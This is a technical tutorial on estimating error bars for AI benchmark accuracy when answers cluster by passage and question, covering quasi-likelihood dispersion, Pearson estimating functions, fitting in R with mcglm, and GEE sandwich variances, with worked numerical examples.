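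V. P. Godambe asked which estimating function is best in a finite sample, before it is solved for an estimate. His criterion divides the function's variance by the square of its expected derivative, and the quasi-score minimises this ratio among functions linear in the data. As Firth notes, this finite-sample optimality doesn't generally carry over to the resulting estimate. *Godambe estimating functions and asymptotic optimal inference* (2011) treats the step from optimal functions to optimal estimators as a separate question and answers it for large samples.

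The optimality results assume that the covariance is right. If it is wrong, the estimates are still consistent as long as the means are right, as Firth points out, but they can be less precise and their standard errors can be wrong. Young and Shah (2024), in *Sandwich regression for accurate and robust estimation*, construct cases in which standard ways of fitting a wrong variance model give estimates with arbitrarily many times the variance of the best estimate available from the same model. For a single average over passages of equal size, though, every passage has the same variance and so gets the same weight, which makes the optimal linear estimate the plain average that evaluators already report.

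### What it costs not to know the distribution

A correct full likelihood can use features of the data that a linear function of the residuals ignores. A blog post named after Wedderburn's paper, *Quasi-Likelihood Functions, Generalized Linear Models, and the Gauss-Newton Method*, shows that the information in a quasi-likelihood, $1/v(\mu)$ per observation (where $v$ is the full variance), is never more than the information in the true likelihood. The two are equal for one-parameter exponential families, such as the Bernoulli distribution for a single right-or-wrong answer and the Poisson distribution for a count. Wedderburn concluded that assuming such a family is the weakest distributional assumption one can make, because it adds no information about the mean beyond what the relation between mean and variance already gives.

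The loss is therefore zero for independent right-or-wrong answers, but it can be large for other data. For continuous measurements with a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavy tails, the average needs twice as many observations as the median, the maximum-likelihood estimate, for the same precision. Firth reports that the efficiency of least squares depends mainly on how skewed the errors are, and that quasi-likelihood remains highly efficient when the excess variation is modest. An estimating function that also uses squared residuals can sometimes do much better, but the best way to combine residuals and squared residuals depends on third and fourth moments, which are hard to estimate. Since evaluators normally want an average anyway, the loss of efficiency seems a smaller worry than getting $\phi$ wrong.

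### Estimating the dispersion

$\phi$ multiplies the whole quasi-score, so it cancels when one sets the quasi-score to zero. The estimated accuracy stays at 70% whatever $\phi$ is, and only the error bar changes. To estimate $\phi$, Wedderburn used the squared residuals. Under the assumptions, $(Y_i-\mu_i)^2/V(\mu_i)$ has mean $\phi$, which suggests

$$\hat\phi=\frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{(y_i-\hat\mu_i)^2}{V(\hat\mu_i)},$$

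where $n$ is the number of units and $p$ the number of parameters in the mean. This is the Pearson dispersion estimate, after Pearson's chi-square statistic, which is the sum. Geyer (2023), in *Stat 5421 Lecture Notes*, points out that dividing by $n-p$ has no exact justification here and is an analogy with ordinary regression.

Geyer applies the estimate to deaths in 58 animal litters in four groups, where littermates tend to have similar outcomes. The estimated dispersion is 2.86, so every standard error grows by a factor of $\sqrt{2.86}=1.69$, while the estimated death rates don't change. In *Quasi-likelihood and M-estimation*, Breheny (2024) simulated 1,000 sets of counts that varied more than a Poisson model allows. Nominal 95% intervals from the Poisson model contained the true value 74.9% of the time, and intervals with an estimated $\phi$ contained it 93.9% of the time. The second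 result is encouraging because those intervals also relied on a wrong assumption, that the variance is a constant multiple of the mean.

### The trap with right-or-wrong answers

The estimate $\hat\phi$ can't detect clustering when it is computed from the 800 individual answers. Each of the 560 correct answers contributes $0.30^2/0.21=0.43$ to the sum and each of the 240 wrong ones contributes $0.70^2/0.21=2.33$. The total is exactly 800, and dividing by 799 gives 1.001. Any other set of 800 answers would also give 800/799, even if the answers within each passage were all right or all wrong. The only exception is when all 800 answers are right or all 800 are wrong, which leaves the estimate undefined.

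This is because 0 and 1 are their own squares, so a single answer with mean $\mu$ must have variance $\mu(1-\mu)$. Mixing easy and hard questions doesn't change this, because the variance within items and the variance between items add up to the same amount. The dependence appears only in the covariances, and a sum of squared single residuals can't detect it because it contains no products of different answers.

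In a post titled *overdispersion* on the mailing list for the R statistical language, Dalgaard (2007) wrote that there is no such thing as overdispersion for binary data. John Maindonald replied that it may well be present but can't be detected from the Pearson statistic, because it is a property of the variances and covariances, not of the sample. Dalgaard largely agreed. Maindonald's version is more useful for benchmarks, where a $\hat\phi$ near 1 could easily be mistaken for evidence that the answers are independent. The same confusion lies behind another post to an R list, *Bug in calculation of overdispersion for quasibinomial grouped data*, which reports that the same Titanic passenger data gave very different dispersions in grouped and ungrouped form. Skrondal and Rabe-Hesketh (2007), in *Redundant Overdispersion Parameters in Multilevel Models for Categorical Responses*, note that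 analysts often include a dispersion parameter for binary data even though it measures nothing.

### Grouping the answers

The remedy is to add up the answers within each passage and treat the 40 totals as the data. Each total has mean $20\mu$. If the 20 answers were independent, its variance would be $20\times0.21=4.2$, and totals would typically lie about 2 away from the average of 14. With the correlations in the example, the variance is $5.7\times4.2=23.9$, and totals typically lie nearly 5 away. The squared residuals of the totals include the products of the residuals of answers about the same passage, so $\hat\phi$ should be near 5.7. The estimate will be rough with only 40 totals. If the totals were normal, its standard error would be about 1.3.

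Other groupings of the same 800 answers give other values:

| Units | Number of units | Expected $\hat\phi$ | Half-width of the 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 800 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Question totals | 200 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Passage totals | 40 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| Run totals | 4 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

The run totals vary less than they would if the answers were independent, because every run contains the same 200 questions, so differences in difficulty don't add to the variation between runs. Dalgaard gives a similar case: a sample of exactly 50 men and 50 women varies less in a sex-linked trait than a random sample of 100 people. Grouping by run therefore reproduces the interval for fixed questions, provided the runs share nothing except the questions, but a variance estimated from only four totals is unreliable. The value of $\phi$ depends on which units the analyst treats as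 independent, not just on the model and the benchmark. The analyst has to choose those units, using the sampling argument about clusters and strata, before any software can estimate $\phi$.

When all $C$ passages have the same number of answers $m$, so that $n=Cm$, scaling by $\hat\phi$ gives

$$\frac{\hat\phi\,\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}{n}=\frac{C}{C-1}\cdot\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{c=1}^{C}(T_c-m\hat\mu)^2,$$

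where $T_c$ is the total for passage $c$. Without the factor $C/(C-1)$, the right-hand side is the usual clustered variance, which adds up the residuals within each cluster and then squares them. For 40 passages, the factor makes the standard error 1.3% larger. Quasi-likelihood and clustered standard errors are therefore almost the same thing in this balanced case, and someone who already clusters by passage gains little by switching.

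In a seminar talk, Morel (2014) applied the clustered formula with this factor to data from 11 litters of mice. It gave a variance of 0.0142 for the estimated proportion, about 5 times the 0.0027 from the binomial formula.

Anyone who thinks overdispersion is plausible should allow for it every time. Geyer advises strongly against first testing whether $\phi$ exceeds 1 and using the wider interval only if the test is significant, because the resulting interval does not account for the test.

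### Why one dispersion fails for unequal passages

Suppose the 800 answers came instead from 20 short passages with 2 questions each and 20 long ones with 8 questions each, still with 4 answers per question and the same correlations. By the design-effect formula, the total for a short passage has 3.3 times its binomial variance and the total for a long passage has 8.1 times, so no single $\phi$ describes both.

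The Pearson estimate weights every passage equally, so it should come out near $(3.3+8.1)/2=5.7$. But the true design effect of the overall average weights passages by their share of the answers, and the long passages supply 640 of the 800, so it is $0.2\times3.3+0.8\times8.1=7.1$. The evaluator would report plus or minus 7.6 points when the right figure is 8.5. Even with $\phi$ estimated perfectly, that interval would cover the truth only about 92% of the time. The clustered formula doesn't have this problem, as long as the evaluator squares each passage's residual without first dividing it by the passage's size.

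*Accounting for overdispersion and clustering in binomial data from N-of-1 trials* (John, Bang and colleagues, 2026) deals with unequal clusters in medical research, combining trials that each compare two treatments repeatedly in a single patient. If patient $j$ has $n_j$ comparisons, with the same correlation $\rho$ between any two, the expected squared Pearson residual is $1+(n_j-1)\rho$, which grows with $n_j$. Each comparison therefore gets the weight $1/[1+(n_j-1)\rho]$. According to VSNi's documentation for its statistics program Genstat, this kind of weighting is equivalent to scaling by a single dispersion only if all the totals, here the $n_j$, are the same size.

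Such weights would make an answer about a short passage count roughly 2.5 times as much as an answer about a long one. The half-width would fall modestly, from 8.5 points to 8.0, the smallest possible for any weighted average. But the weighted average estimates the same accuracy as the plain one only if the model does equally well on both kinds of passage. If it scored 78% on the short ones and 68% on the long ones, the plain average would be 70.0% and the weighted one 71.8%. An evaluator who has promised the average over all questions should probably keep the plain average and correct only its error bar. With either average, a formula that lets the variance depend on passage size needs estimates of the correlations themselves, which a single $\hat\phi$ can't provide.

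## How does the Pearson estimating function estimate the correlations?

The covariance of two answers is the average product of their residuals. A table of 800 answers contains thousands of these products, so an evaluator can estimate the correlations by averaging the relevant ones. Bonat and Jørgensen (2015), in *Multivariate Covariance Generalized Linear Models*, built a general method on this idea, extending earlier work by Jørgensen and Knudsen (2004). In their method, the quasi-score still estimates the accuracy, and a Pearson estimating function, made from squares and products of residuals, estimates the variances and correlations. Neither function requires a full probability distribution.

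### Building the covariance from known matrices

The covariance matrix $C$ of $n$ answers has their variances on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair elsewhere. Bonat and Jørgensen write it as

$$C=V^{1/2}\,\Omega\,V^{1/2}.$$

$V$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $\mu_i(1-\mu_i)$, so $V^{1/2}$ holds the standard deviations of right-or-wrong answers. $\Omega$ describes how the answers depend on each other. For questions nested in passages, a suitable choice is

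$$\Omega=\tau_0 I+\tau_1 Z_{\text{question}}+\tau_2 Z_{\text{passage}}.$$

The analyst knows the $Z$ matrices from the design of the benchmark and has to estimate only the three $\tau$'s. Bonat and Jørgensen call such a sum a matrix linear predictor because it adds up known matrices multiplied by unknown coefficients, as the linear predictor in a regression does with known variables.

Take a tiny table with six answers: two to question A, two to question B and two to question C. Questions A and B concern one passage and question C concerns another. With the answers in that order, each six-by-six matrix divides into two-by-two blocks, with one row and one column of blocks for each question. Writing $H$ for a block of four ones and $0$ for a block of four zeros,

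$$Z_{\text{question}}=\begin{pmatrix}H&0&0\\0&H&0\\0&0&H\end{pmatrix},\qquad Z_{\text{passage}}=\begin{pmatrix}H&H&0\\H&H&0\\0&0&H\end{pmatrix}.$$

An entry of $Z_{\text{question}}$ is 1 when the two answers share a question, and an entry of $Z_{\text{passage}}$ is 1 when they share a passage. The identity matrix $I$ has ones only on the diagonal. $\Omega$ therefore has $\tau_0+\tau_1+\tau_2$ on the diagonal, $\tau_1+\tau_2$ for two answers to one question, $\tau_2$ for answers to different questions about one passage, and 0 for answers about different passages. In the passage example, the true shares of variance are $\tau_0=0.50$ for single answers, $\tau_1=0.30$ for questions and $\tau_2=0.20$ for passages.

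The blocks can differ in size. De Freitas, Carlos and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesis tests for multiple responses regression*, give a similar matrix for three patients who attended three, two and one of their appointments. Other kinds of dependence need other matrices. For example, a seed shared by a whole run would add a matrix with ones in the entries that pair answers from the same run.

### What the products look like

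With an accuracy of 0.70, a correct answer has a residual of 0.30 and a wrong one has a residual of −0.70. The product for a pair is therefore 0.09 if both answers are right, −0.21 if only one is, and 0.49 if both are wrong. The correlations in the passage example imply these frequencies:

| Pair of answers | Number of pairs | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
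| Same question | 1,200 | 59.5% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 0.105 |
| Different questions, same passage | 6,400 | 53.2% | 33.6% | 13.2% | 0.042 |
| Different passages | 312,000 | 49.0% | 42.0% | 9.0% | 0 |

Every answer has variance 0.21, so the products for different questions about one passage should average $0.21\,\tau_2$, and $\tau_2=0.042/0.21=0.20$. The products for one question should average $0.21(\tau_1+\tau_2)$, so $\tau_1=0.105/0.21-0.20=0.30$. The squared residuals average 0.21, so the $\tau$'s sum to 1 and $\tau_0=1-0.30-0.20=0.50$.

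These three numbers are enough to compute the error bar. Each row of $C$ adds up to $0.21(\tau_0+4\tau_1+20\tau_2)=0.21\times5.7$, since each question has 4 answers and each passage has 20. The factor of 5.7 is the design effect found earlier by counting covariances, and it gives the same error bar of plus or minus 7.6 points.

### The estimating function

Simple averages work here because all the passages have the same size. For the general case, Bonat and Jørgensen use one equation for each unknown $\lambda$ in the covariance, here each of the $\tau$'s:

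$$\psi_\lambda=\operatorname{tr}\big[W_\lambda(rr^{\top}-C)\big]=0,\qquad W_\lambda=-\frac{\partial C^{-1}}{\partial\lambda}=C^{-1}\frac{\partial C}{\partial\lambda}C^{-1}.$$

The vector $r$ contains the residuals, so $rr^{\top}$ is the table of all their squares and products. The trace, $\operatorname{tr}$, adds up the diagonal of a matrix. Multiplying out gives

$$\psi_\lambda=\sum_{j}\sum_{k}(W_\lambda)_{jk}\,(r_jr_k-C_{jk}),$$

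a weighted sum of the differences between the observed products and their expected values. At the true parameters, $r_jr_k$ has mean $C_{jk}$, so the whole sum has mean zero. That argument uses no assumption beyond the means and covariances.

The weights $W_\lambda$ come from the normal distribution. When the data are normal, these weights turn $\psi_\lambda$ into the ordinary score function (Holst and Jørgensen, 2015, *Generalized linear longitudinal mixed models with linear covariance structure*). Right-or-wrong answers aren't normal, so the weights may not be the best ones for a benchmark, although the equations still have mean zero.

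In the passage example, the weights make no difference. All pairs of the same kind get the same weight, so the three equations depend on the data only through the averages of the squares, the same-question products and the same-passage products. The only solution matches all three averages, as in the calculation above.

The weights do matter when passages have different numbers of questions. The example in the previous section had 20 short passages with 2 questions each and 20 long ones with 8. A short passage has 16 pairs of answers to different questions and a long one has 448, so a simple average over pairs would depend almost entirely on the long passages. The equation for $\tau_2$ weights each product by one over the square of its passage's design effect. The design effect is 3.3 for a short passage and 8.1 for a long one, so a product from a short passage gets about six times the weight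 of a product from a long one. This reduces the influence of a long passage from 28 times that of a short one to a little under 5 times.

Unlike the single dispersion $\phi$, the three estimated $\tau$'s let the dispersion vary with passage length, implying 3.3 for a short passage and 8.1 for a long one. The quasi-score with the fitted $C$ would weight short passages more heavily, but $C$ also gives the variance of the plain average, which is the sum of all the entries of $C$ divided by $n^2$. This gives the correct half-width of 8.5 points.

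*Flexible Tweedie regression models for continuous data* (Bonat and Kokonendji, 2016) compared estimation using the Pearson function with maximum likelihood in simulations of independent, continuous data, such as rainfall amounts. The two methods gave similar estimates, standard errors and coverage, and the Pearson approach was faster and easier to compute. This is encouraging, but because the data were independent, the simulations tested the Pearson function only on squared residuals, while a benchmark's correlations are estimated from products of different residuals.

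### Alternating between accuracy and correlations

The two sets of equations depend on each other. The residuals require an accuracy, and the best weights for estimating the accuracy require the correlations. Write $\beta$ for the parameters of the mean and $\psi_\beta=D^{\top}C^{-1}(y-\mu)$ for the quasi-score. Bonat and Jørgensen alternate between two updates:

$$\beta_{\text{new}}=\beta-S_\beta^{-1}\psi_\beta(\beta,\lambda),\qquad \lambda_{\text{new}}=\lambda-S_\lambda^{-1}\psi_\lambda(\beta_{\text{new}},\lambda).$$

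Each $S$ is a sensitivity matrix containing the expected derivatives of the estimating functions. $S_\beta$ is $-D^{\top}C^{-1}D$, and the entry of $S_\lambda$ for parameters $i$ and $j$ is $-\operatorname{tr}(W_iCW_jC)$. Jørgensen and Knudsen named this iterative procedure the chaser algorithm.

Suppose the evaluator starts the passage example with an accuracy of 0.70 and with independent answers, $\tau=(1,0,0)$. The accuracy update changes nothing. If the observed averages are 0.21, 0.105 and 0.042, the three Pearson functions equal 0, 1,200 and 3,760, so the products within questions and passages are much larger than independence predicts. The changes in the $\tau$'s solve

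$$\begin{aligned}800\,\Delta_0+800\,\Delta_1+800\,\Delta_2&=0\\800\,\Delta_0+3200\,\Delta_1+3200\,\Delta_2&=1200\\800\,\Delta_0+3200\,\Delta_1+16000\,\Delta_2&=3760.\end{aligned}$$

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives $\Delta_2=0.20$. Then $\Delta_1=0.30$ and $\Delta_0=-0.50$, so the algorithm reaches $(0.50, 0.30, 0.20)$ in one step, and further rounds change nothing. With unequal passages or several accuracies to estimate, it normally needs more rounds.

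A step can also overshoot to values for which $C$ is no longer a valid covariance matrix. $C$ can be valid even when some $\tau$'s are negative. In the passage example, $\tau_0$, $\tau_0+4\tau_1$ and $\tau_0+4\tau_1+20\tau_2$ must all be positive. Bonat and Jørgensen offer a variant, the reciprocal likelihood algorithm, which shortens the step until $C$ is valid again.

The separate updates work because of a property that Jørgensen and Knudsen called insensitivity. Differentiating the quasi-score with respect to a covariance parameter gives

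$$\frac{\partial\psi_\beta}{\partial\lambda}=-D^{\top}W_\lambda(y-\mu),$$

which has mean zero because the residuals do. A small error in a correlation therefore has no systematic effect on the equation for the accuracy. Holst and Jørgensen draw two further conclusions: the estimated accuracy changes only slowly as the correlations change, and having to estimate the correlations adds nothing to its large-sample variance. The reverse does not hold, since the accuracy appears in both the residuals and $V$. This is why the algorithm updates $\beta$ first and uses the new value when it updates $\lambda$.

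Insensitivity concerns the estimate, not its error bar, which still depends on the $\tau$'s.

### Correcting for the estimated accuracy

The evaluator has to calculate residuals from the estimated accuracy, which lies closer to the data than the true accuracy does, so the products are slightly too small. In the passage example, each average product is too small by the variance of the estimated accuracy, about 0.0015. This hardly changes the average square of 0.21, but it lowers the passage average from 0.042 to 0.0405. The estimate of $\tau_2$ would then tend to be about 0.194 instead of 0.20.

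Jørgensen and Knudsen's correction adds a term to the Pearson function:

$$\psi_\lambda+\operatorname{tr}\big[D^{\top}W_\lambda D\,(D^{\top}C^{-1}D)^{-1}\big]=0.$$

This correction is equivalent to adding the covariance of the two fitted means to every product of residuals, which here restores the missing 0.0015. For equal passages, the corrected equations multiply the estimated variance of the score by exactly 40/39. Scaling by the dispersion of the passage totals gave the same factor, so in this case, with the right $Z$ matrices, both methods give the same error bar. The Pearson estimating function also estimates the separate contributions of questions and passages, which an evaluator needs to decide whether to write more questions or find more passages.

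In simulations, Holst and Jørgensen found almost negligible bias except in their smallest datasets, which had 5 clusters of 10 observations. There the correction improved some parameter estimates and made others worse. In larger datasets it almost always moved the estimates slightly towards the true values. The correction takes little extra work and seems worth using.

### Fitting the model in R

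Bonat maintains mcglm, a free package for the statistical language R. Bonat (2026), in *Multivariate Covariance Generalized Linear Models*, the manual for version 0.9.0, documents functions that build the matrices from columns of the data. For a table `d` with one row per answer, the passage example would look like this:

```r
library(mcglm)
Z0 <- mc_id(d)
Z1 <- mc_mixed(~ 0 + question, data = d)
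Z2 <- mc_mixed(~ 0 + passage, data = d)

fit <- mcglm(
  linear_pred = c(score ~ 1),
  matrix_pred = list(c(Z0, Z1, Z2)),
  link = "logit",
  variance = "binomialP",
  power_fixed = TRUE,
  data = d,
  control_algorithm = list(correct = TRUE)
)
summary(fit)
```

The formula `score ~ 1` specifies a single accuracy for all answers. `question` and `passage` must be factors, R's type for categories, and every question needs its own label. If the first question about each passage had the label "1", $Z_{\text{question}}$ would link answers to questions on 40 unrelated passages. The bias correction is off by default, according to the manual, so the code switches it on.

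With the logit link, the package reports the log odds of a correct answer. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to log odds of 0.85, with a standard error of about 0.18 in the passage example. Multiplying that standard error by $0.70\times0.30$ gives the standard error of the accuracy, 3.9 percentage points. Converting the ends of the log-odds interval to accuracies gives an interval of 61.9% to 77.0%. An interval converted this way always stays between 0% and 100%.

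The package also handles several outcomes at once, such as correctness and response length, and estimates the correlation between them. An unstructured option gives every pair of positions within a cluster its own parameter, but with 20 answers per passage that would mean estimating 190 parameters from 40 passages. *Hypothesis tests for multiple responses regression models in R* (2022) describes a companion package, htmcglm, that tests hypotheses about the coefficients and the $\tau$'s.

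### How well can the correlations be known?

The standard errors of all the estimates come from the Godambe information $J$, whose inverse is the large-sample covariance matrix of the estimates:

$$J^{-1}=S^{-1}K\,S^{-\top}.$$

$S$ is the joint sensitivity matrix, and the variability matrix $K$ is the covariance matrix of the estimating functions. For the quasi-score, $K_\beta=-S_\beta$, and the variance of the estimated accuracy reduces to $(D^{\top}C^{-1}D)^{-1}$, which requires only second moments.

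The Pearson functions are already made of squares and products, so their variances involve fourth moments, and their covariances with the quasi-score involve third moments. Bonat and Jørgensen give the variability for parameters $i$ and $j$ as

$$K_{ij}=2\operatorname{tr}(W_iCW_jC)+\sum_l\kappa_l\,(W_i)_{ll}(W_j)_{ll}.$$

Here $\kappa_l$, the fourth cumulant of observation $l$, is the mean of $r_l^4$ minus three times the squared variance. It is zero for normal data. With the first term alone, the standard error of $\tau_2$ in the passage example would be about 0.065. An estimate of 0.20 would then have a 95% interval from about 0.07 to 0.33, even with 800 answers.

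Bonat and Jørgensen estimate the third and fourth moments from the residuals, which avoids assuming a distribution. They acknowledge that this makes the standard errors of the covariance parameters more variable, particularly in small samples.

For correlated right-or-wrong answers there is a further difficulty, because the formula includes the fourth cumulants of single answers but no joint cumulants of several answers. When the answers are independent, the joint cumulants are zero. When they share a passage, they usually aren't. Compare two invented populations of passages:

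- The model's accuracy is 49.5% on half the passages and 90.5% on the other half.
- The model's accuracy is 8.5% on one passage in ten and 76.8% on the rest.

Both populations have a mean of 70% and a variance between passages of 0.042, and all their covariances can be the same. In the first, every passage is equally far from the mean, so even a small sample of passages gives the variance almost exactly if each has enough questions. In the second, the estimate depends on how many of the rare hard passages the sample includes. With 40 passages, its standard error would be about 0.018, more than 40% of the true variance. Single answers have the same fourth cumulant in both populations, about −0.055, so the formula gives the same standard error for both and must be wrong for at least one.

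Holst and Jørgensen avoid this omission by measuring how much each cluster's contribution to the estimating functions varies. This captures the joint moments, but estimates them poorly when there are few clusters. In their simulations, which used 5 or 25 clusters of counts or continuous measurements, nominal 95% intervals covered the true variance components 80–95% of the time, compared with 94–98% for the regression coefficients. An earlier version of the work, their *Efficient and Robust Estimation* (2010), found the opposite error with 15 clusters. Intervals for the variance and correlation parameters typically had 99–100% coverage, so they were too wide. In the 2015 paper's analysis of growth bands in herring ear bones, one variance component was estimated as 0.028 with a standard error of 2.7, too large for the estimate to be useful.

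De Freitas and colleagues obtained better results with the formula for $K$, including for right-or-wrong data. When they tested the true values of the $\tau$'s at the 5% level, the tests for a single outcome rejected them about 8% of the time at the smallest sample size and close to 5% at sample sizes of 250 or more. But they simulated independent observations, for which the missing joint cumulants are zero, so their results support using the formula to test whether there is any correlation more than to judge how large a correlation is.

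An evaluator should therefore treat the estimated $\tau$'s as rough guides for planning. The error bar on the accuracy is less affected, because it uses the $\tau$'s but not their standard errors.

### What right-or-wrong scores rule out

The framework also covers counts and continuous measurements, so it permits covariances that 0/1 scores cannot have. A right-or-wrong answer with mean $\mu$ must have variance $\mu(1-\mu)$, which requires $\tau_0+\tau_1+\tau_2=1$ and a power parameter of 1 in mcglm's variance function, so the code above doesn't estimate the power parameter.

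With equal passages, a single accuracy and no bias correction, the estimates satisfy this constraint automatically. The correction raises the sum to about 1.007 in the passage example, which is harmless. With unequal passages or several accuracies, the equations do not force the sum to be 1. A sum far from 1 is a warning that the means or the $Z$ matrices may be wrong.

Correlations have limits too. Suppose two answers have means $\mu_1\le\mu_2$. They cannot both be right more often than the harder question is answered correctly, so their covariance is at most $\mu_1-\mu_1\mu_2$ and their correlation is at most

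$$\sqrt{\frac{\mu_1(1-\mu_2)}{\mu_2(1-\mu_1)}}.$$

The limit is 1 if the means are equal, but only 0.15 if a model gets 95% of the easy questions right and 30% of the hard ones. If an analyst then fits separate accuracies to the two types and a common $\tau_2$ of 0.20, no set of right-or-wrong answers could have the resulting covariance. The software may give no warning, because the same matrix would be valid for continuous data. The single-accuracy model avoids this conflict because it treats each question's difficulty as part of the random variation.

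### The error bar depends on the chosen matrices

Bonat and Jørgensen stress that the standard errors of the mean parameters depend directly on the covariance structure. In their analysis of a health survey of 5,190 Australians, allowing for extra variation left the estimated coefficients much the same as in a Poisson model but made the confidence intervals for nights spent in hospital about five times as wide.

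Leaving out a matrix has a similar effect on a benchmark. Without $Z_{\text{passage}}$, the fit to the passage example would still estimate the accuracy at 70%, with $\tau_1$ close to 0.50, but the half-width would be 5.0 points, the same as when clustering by question alone. The nominal 95% interval would contain the population accuracy only about 81% of the time. Better estimates of $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ wouldn't help, because the model has no parameter for the missing covariance. A sandwich variance, which mcglm can also compute, guards against this mistake by taking the spread of the passage residuals directly from the data.

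## What if the working covariance is wrong?

*Longitudinal data analysis using generalized linear models* (Liang and Zeger, 1986) showed how to get a valid error bar even when the fit leaves out part of the correlation, such as that between questions about one passage. Liang and Zeger had medical studies in mind, such as one recording children's respiratory disease every three months, and they expected the assumed correlations to be wrong often. Their method, generalized estimating equations (GEE), estimates the means with the quasi-score. The analyst's assumed covariance, called the working covariance, determines the weights in the quasi-score, but the error bar comes from the observed spread of the clusters.

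### Deriving the sandwich variance

Suppose there are $G$ clusters. For cluster $c$, write $y_c$ for its answers, $\mu_c$ for their means, $D_c$ for the derivatives of the means with respect to $\beta$, and $V_c$ for the working covariance. The estimate solves

$$U(\beta)=\sum_{c=1}^{G}D_c^{\top}V_c^{-1}(y_c-\mu_c)=0.$$

If the means are right, every residual has mean zero at the true $\beta$, so $U$ has mean zero whatever $V_c$ is. A wrong working covariance therefore doesn't bias the estimate in large samples.

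The same straight-line approximation as before gives the error of the estimate:

$$\hat\beta-\beta\approx A^{-1}U(\beta),\qquad A=\sum_c D_c^{\top}V_c^{-1}D_c.$$

Its variance is therefore $A^{-1}\operatorname{Var}(U)A^{-1}$. Because the clusters are independent, the variance of $U$ is the sum of their separate variances. With $\Sigma_c$ for the true covariance of the answers in cluster $c$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\beta)\approx A^{-1}BA^{-1},\qquad B=\sum_c D_c^{\top}V_c^{-1}\,\Sigma_c\,V_c^{-1}D_c.$$

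If the working covariance is right, $V_c=\Sigma_c$, so $B=A$ and the variance reduces to $A^{-1}$. This model-based variance is wrong when $V_c$ is wrong. Liang and Zeger instead replace the unknown $\Sigma_c$ with $r_cr_c^{\top}$, the matrix of squares and products of the cluster's residuals. Statisticians call the result the sandwich variance because $B$ lies between two copies of $A^{-1}$.

One passage's residuals give a very poor estimate of its covariance matrix, because the matrix has 400 entries and the passage has only 20 answers. But $B$ depends only on a weighted sum over all the passages, and the errors average out as the number of passages grows.

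In the passage example, a working covariance with a correlation of 0.50 within questions and none between them gives $A=1{,}524$. The model-based standard error is $\sqrt{1/1524}$, or 2.6 points, and the half-width is 5.0. The passage totals vary more than this covariance implies, so $B$ should be near 3,474 instead of 1,524. The sandwich standard error is then $\sqrt{3474}/1524$, or 3.9 points, which restores the half-width of 7.6.

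### The clustered formula as a special case

Now take the simplest model, with a single accuracy $\mu$ for all $n$ answers and a working covariance that treats them as independent, each with variance $v$. The quasi-score is $\sum_c\sum_i(y_{ci}-\mu)/v$, so the estimate is the plain average. $A$ is $n/v$, and $B$ is the sum of the squared residual totals divided by $v^2$. The $v$'s cancel:

$$A^{-1}BA^{-1}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_c\Big(\sum_i r_{ci}\Big)^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\Big[\sum_c\sum_i r_{ci}^2+\sum_c\sum_{i\ne j}r_{ci}r_{cj}\Big].$$

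This is the clustered formula that Miller recommends for benchmarks. The squares give the naive variance and the products add the covariances within clusters. Someone who computes Miller's clustered standard error is already using GEE with the simplest working covariance.

When every cluster has $m$ answers, each cluster's residual total is $m$ times the difference between its average and the overall average, so the formula becomes $\frac{1}{G^2}\sum_c(\bar y_c-\bar y)^2$. Apart from a factor of $G/(G-1)$, this is the squared standard error from treating the cluster averages as the data, so an evaluator with equal clusters can do the whole analysis in a spreadsheet. In the passage example, the 40 passage averages have a standard deviation of about 24.5 points, and dividing by $\sqrt{40}$ gives a standard error of 3.9 points.

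### What still has to be true

The sandwich variance allows for any correlation within a cluster but assumes that clusters are independent of one another. An evaluator who treats each question as a cluster therefore gets plus or minus 5.0 points again, however flexible the working covariance is. A seed shared by a whole run would correlate scores across all the passages and require a two-way version of the formula. There must also be many clusters, because Liang and Zeger proved their result as the number of clusters grows without limit, and with few clusters the sandwich variance tends to be too small.

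The model for the means must also be right. This requirement is weak for a plain average, since the share of correct answers in the sample approaches the share in the population however the answers are distributed, but it is stronger for a regression. Suppose an analyst assumes that a new prompt changes the log odds of a correct answer equally for easy and hard questions, when it helps only with the hard ones. The estimate then approaches a compromise between the two effects, and the sandwich variance gives an accurate error bar for that compromise.

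Liang and Zeger also require that, unless the working correlation is right, whether an answer is missing must not depend on the other answers. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had a serious case of missing data in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*. They asked language models to judge whether AI agents had broken a safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning and counted how often the verdict flipped. One judge, Gemini 3 Flash, often returned output that their program couldn't read. Among the readable verdicts, the flip rate was 7.6 percentage points higher after rewording than after repeating the same prompt. If every unreadable verdict counts as a flip, the difference is 26.6 points. Changing the variance formula can't narrow that range, because the range comes from unobserved verdicts.

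### What a good working covariance buys

The sandwich variance is valid for any working covariance, so the usual reason not to always assume independence is efficiency. Liang and Zeger compared estimates of a slope in clusters of ten observations. When the true correlation was 0.3, every working correlation they tried was at least 95% as efficient as the correct one, meaning that the variance with the correct correlation was at least 95% of the variance with the one used.

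At a correlation of 0.7 the choice mattered more. When all pairs in a cluster had the same correlation (an exchangeable structure), assuming independence kept 99% of the efficiency, assuming correlations that fade with distance kept 72%, and assuming that only neighbouring observations are correlated kept 23%. The last of these working matrices is not a valid correlation matrix, because it implies that alternately adding and subtracting the ten observations gives a total with negative variance, proportional to $10-2\times9\times0.7=-2.6$. Assuming the wrong correlations can therefore be much less efficient than assuming independence. *Modelling of covariance structures in generalised estimating equations for longitudinal data* (2006) also warns of large efficiency losses.

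Independence did well in that comparison because all the clusters had ten observations. With sizes spread evenly from 1 to 8, its efficiency fell to 82%. For a single average, *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives design effects that show the gain. With $n_c$ answers in cluster $c$, $n$ in total and correlation $\rho$, they are

$$\frac{\sum_c n_c[1+(n_c-1)\rho]}{n}\ \text{(independent)},\qquad \frac{n}{\sum_c n_c/[1+(n_c-1)\rho]}\ \text{(exchangeable)}.$$

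Suppose a benchmark has 20 passages with 2 questions each and 20 with 20 questions each, with one answer per question. Accuracy is 70% on both kinds of passage, and scores on the same passage have a correlation of 0.5. The design effect is 9.7 with an independence working covariance and 6.8 with an exchangeable one. Switching to the exchangeable one would cut the half-width of the 95% interval from 13.3 points to 11.2. Achieving the same cut with the independence working covariance would take about 40% more passages.

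### When the weights change the answer

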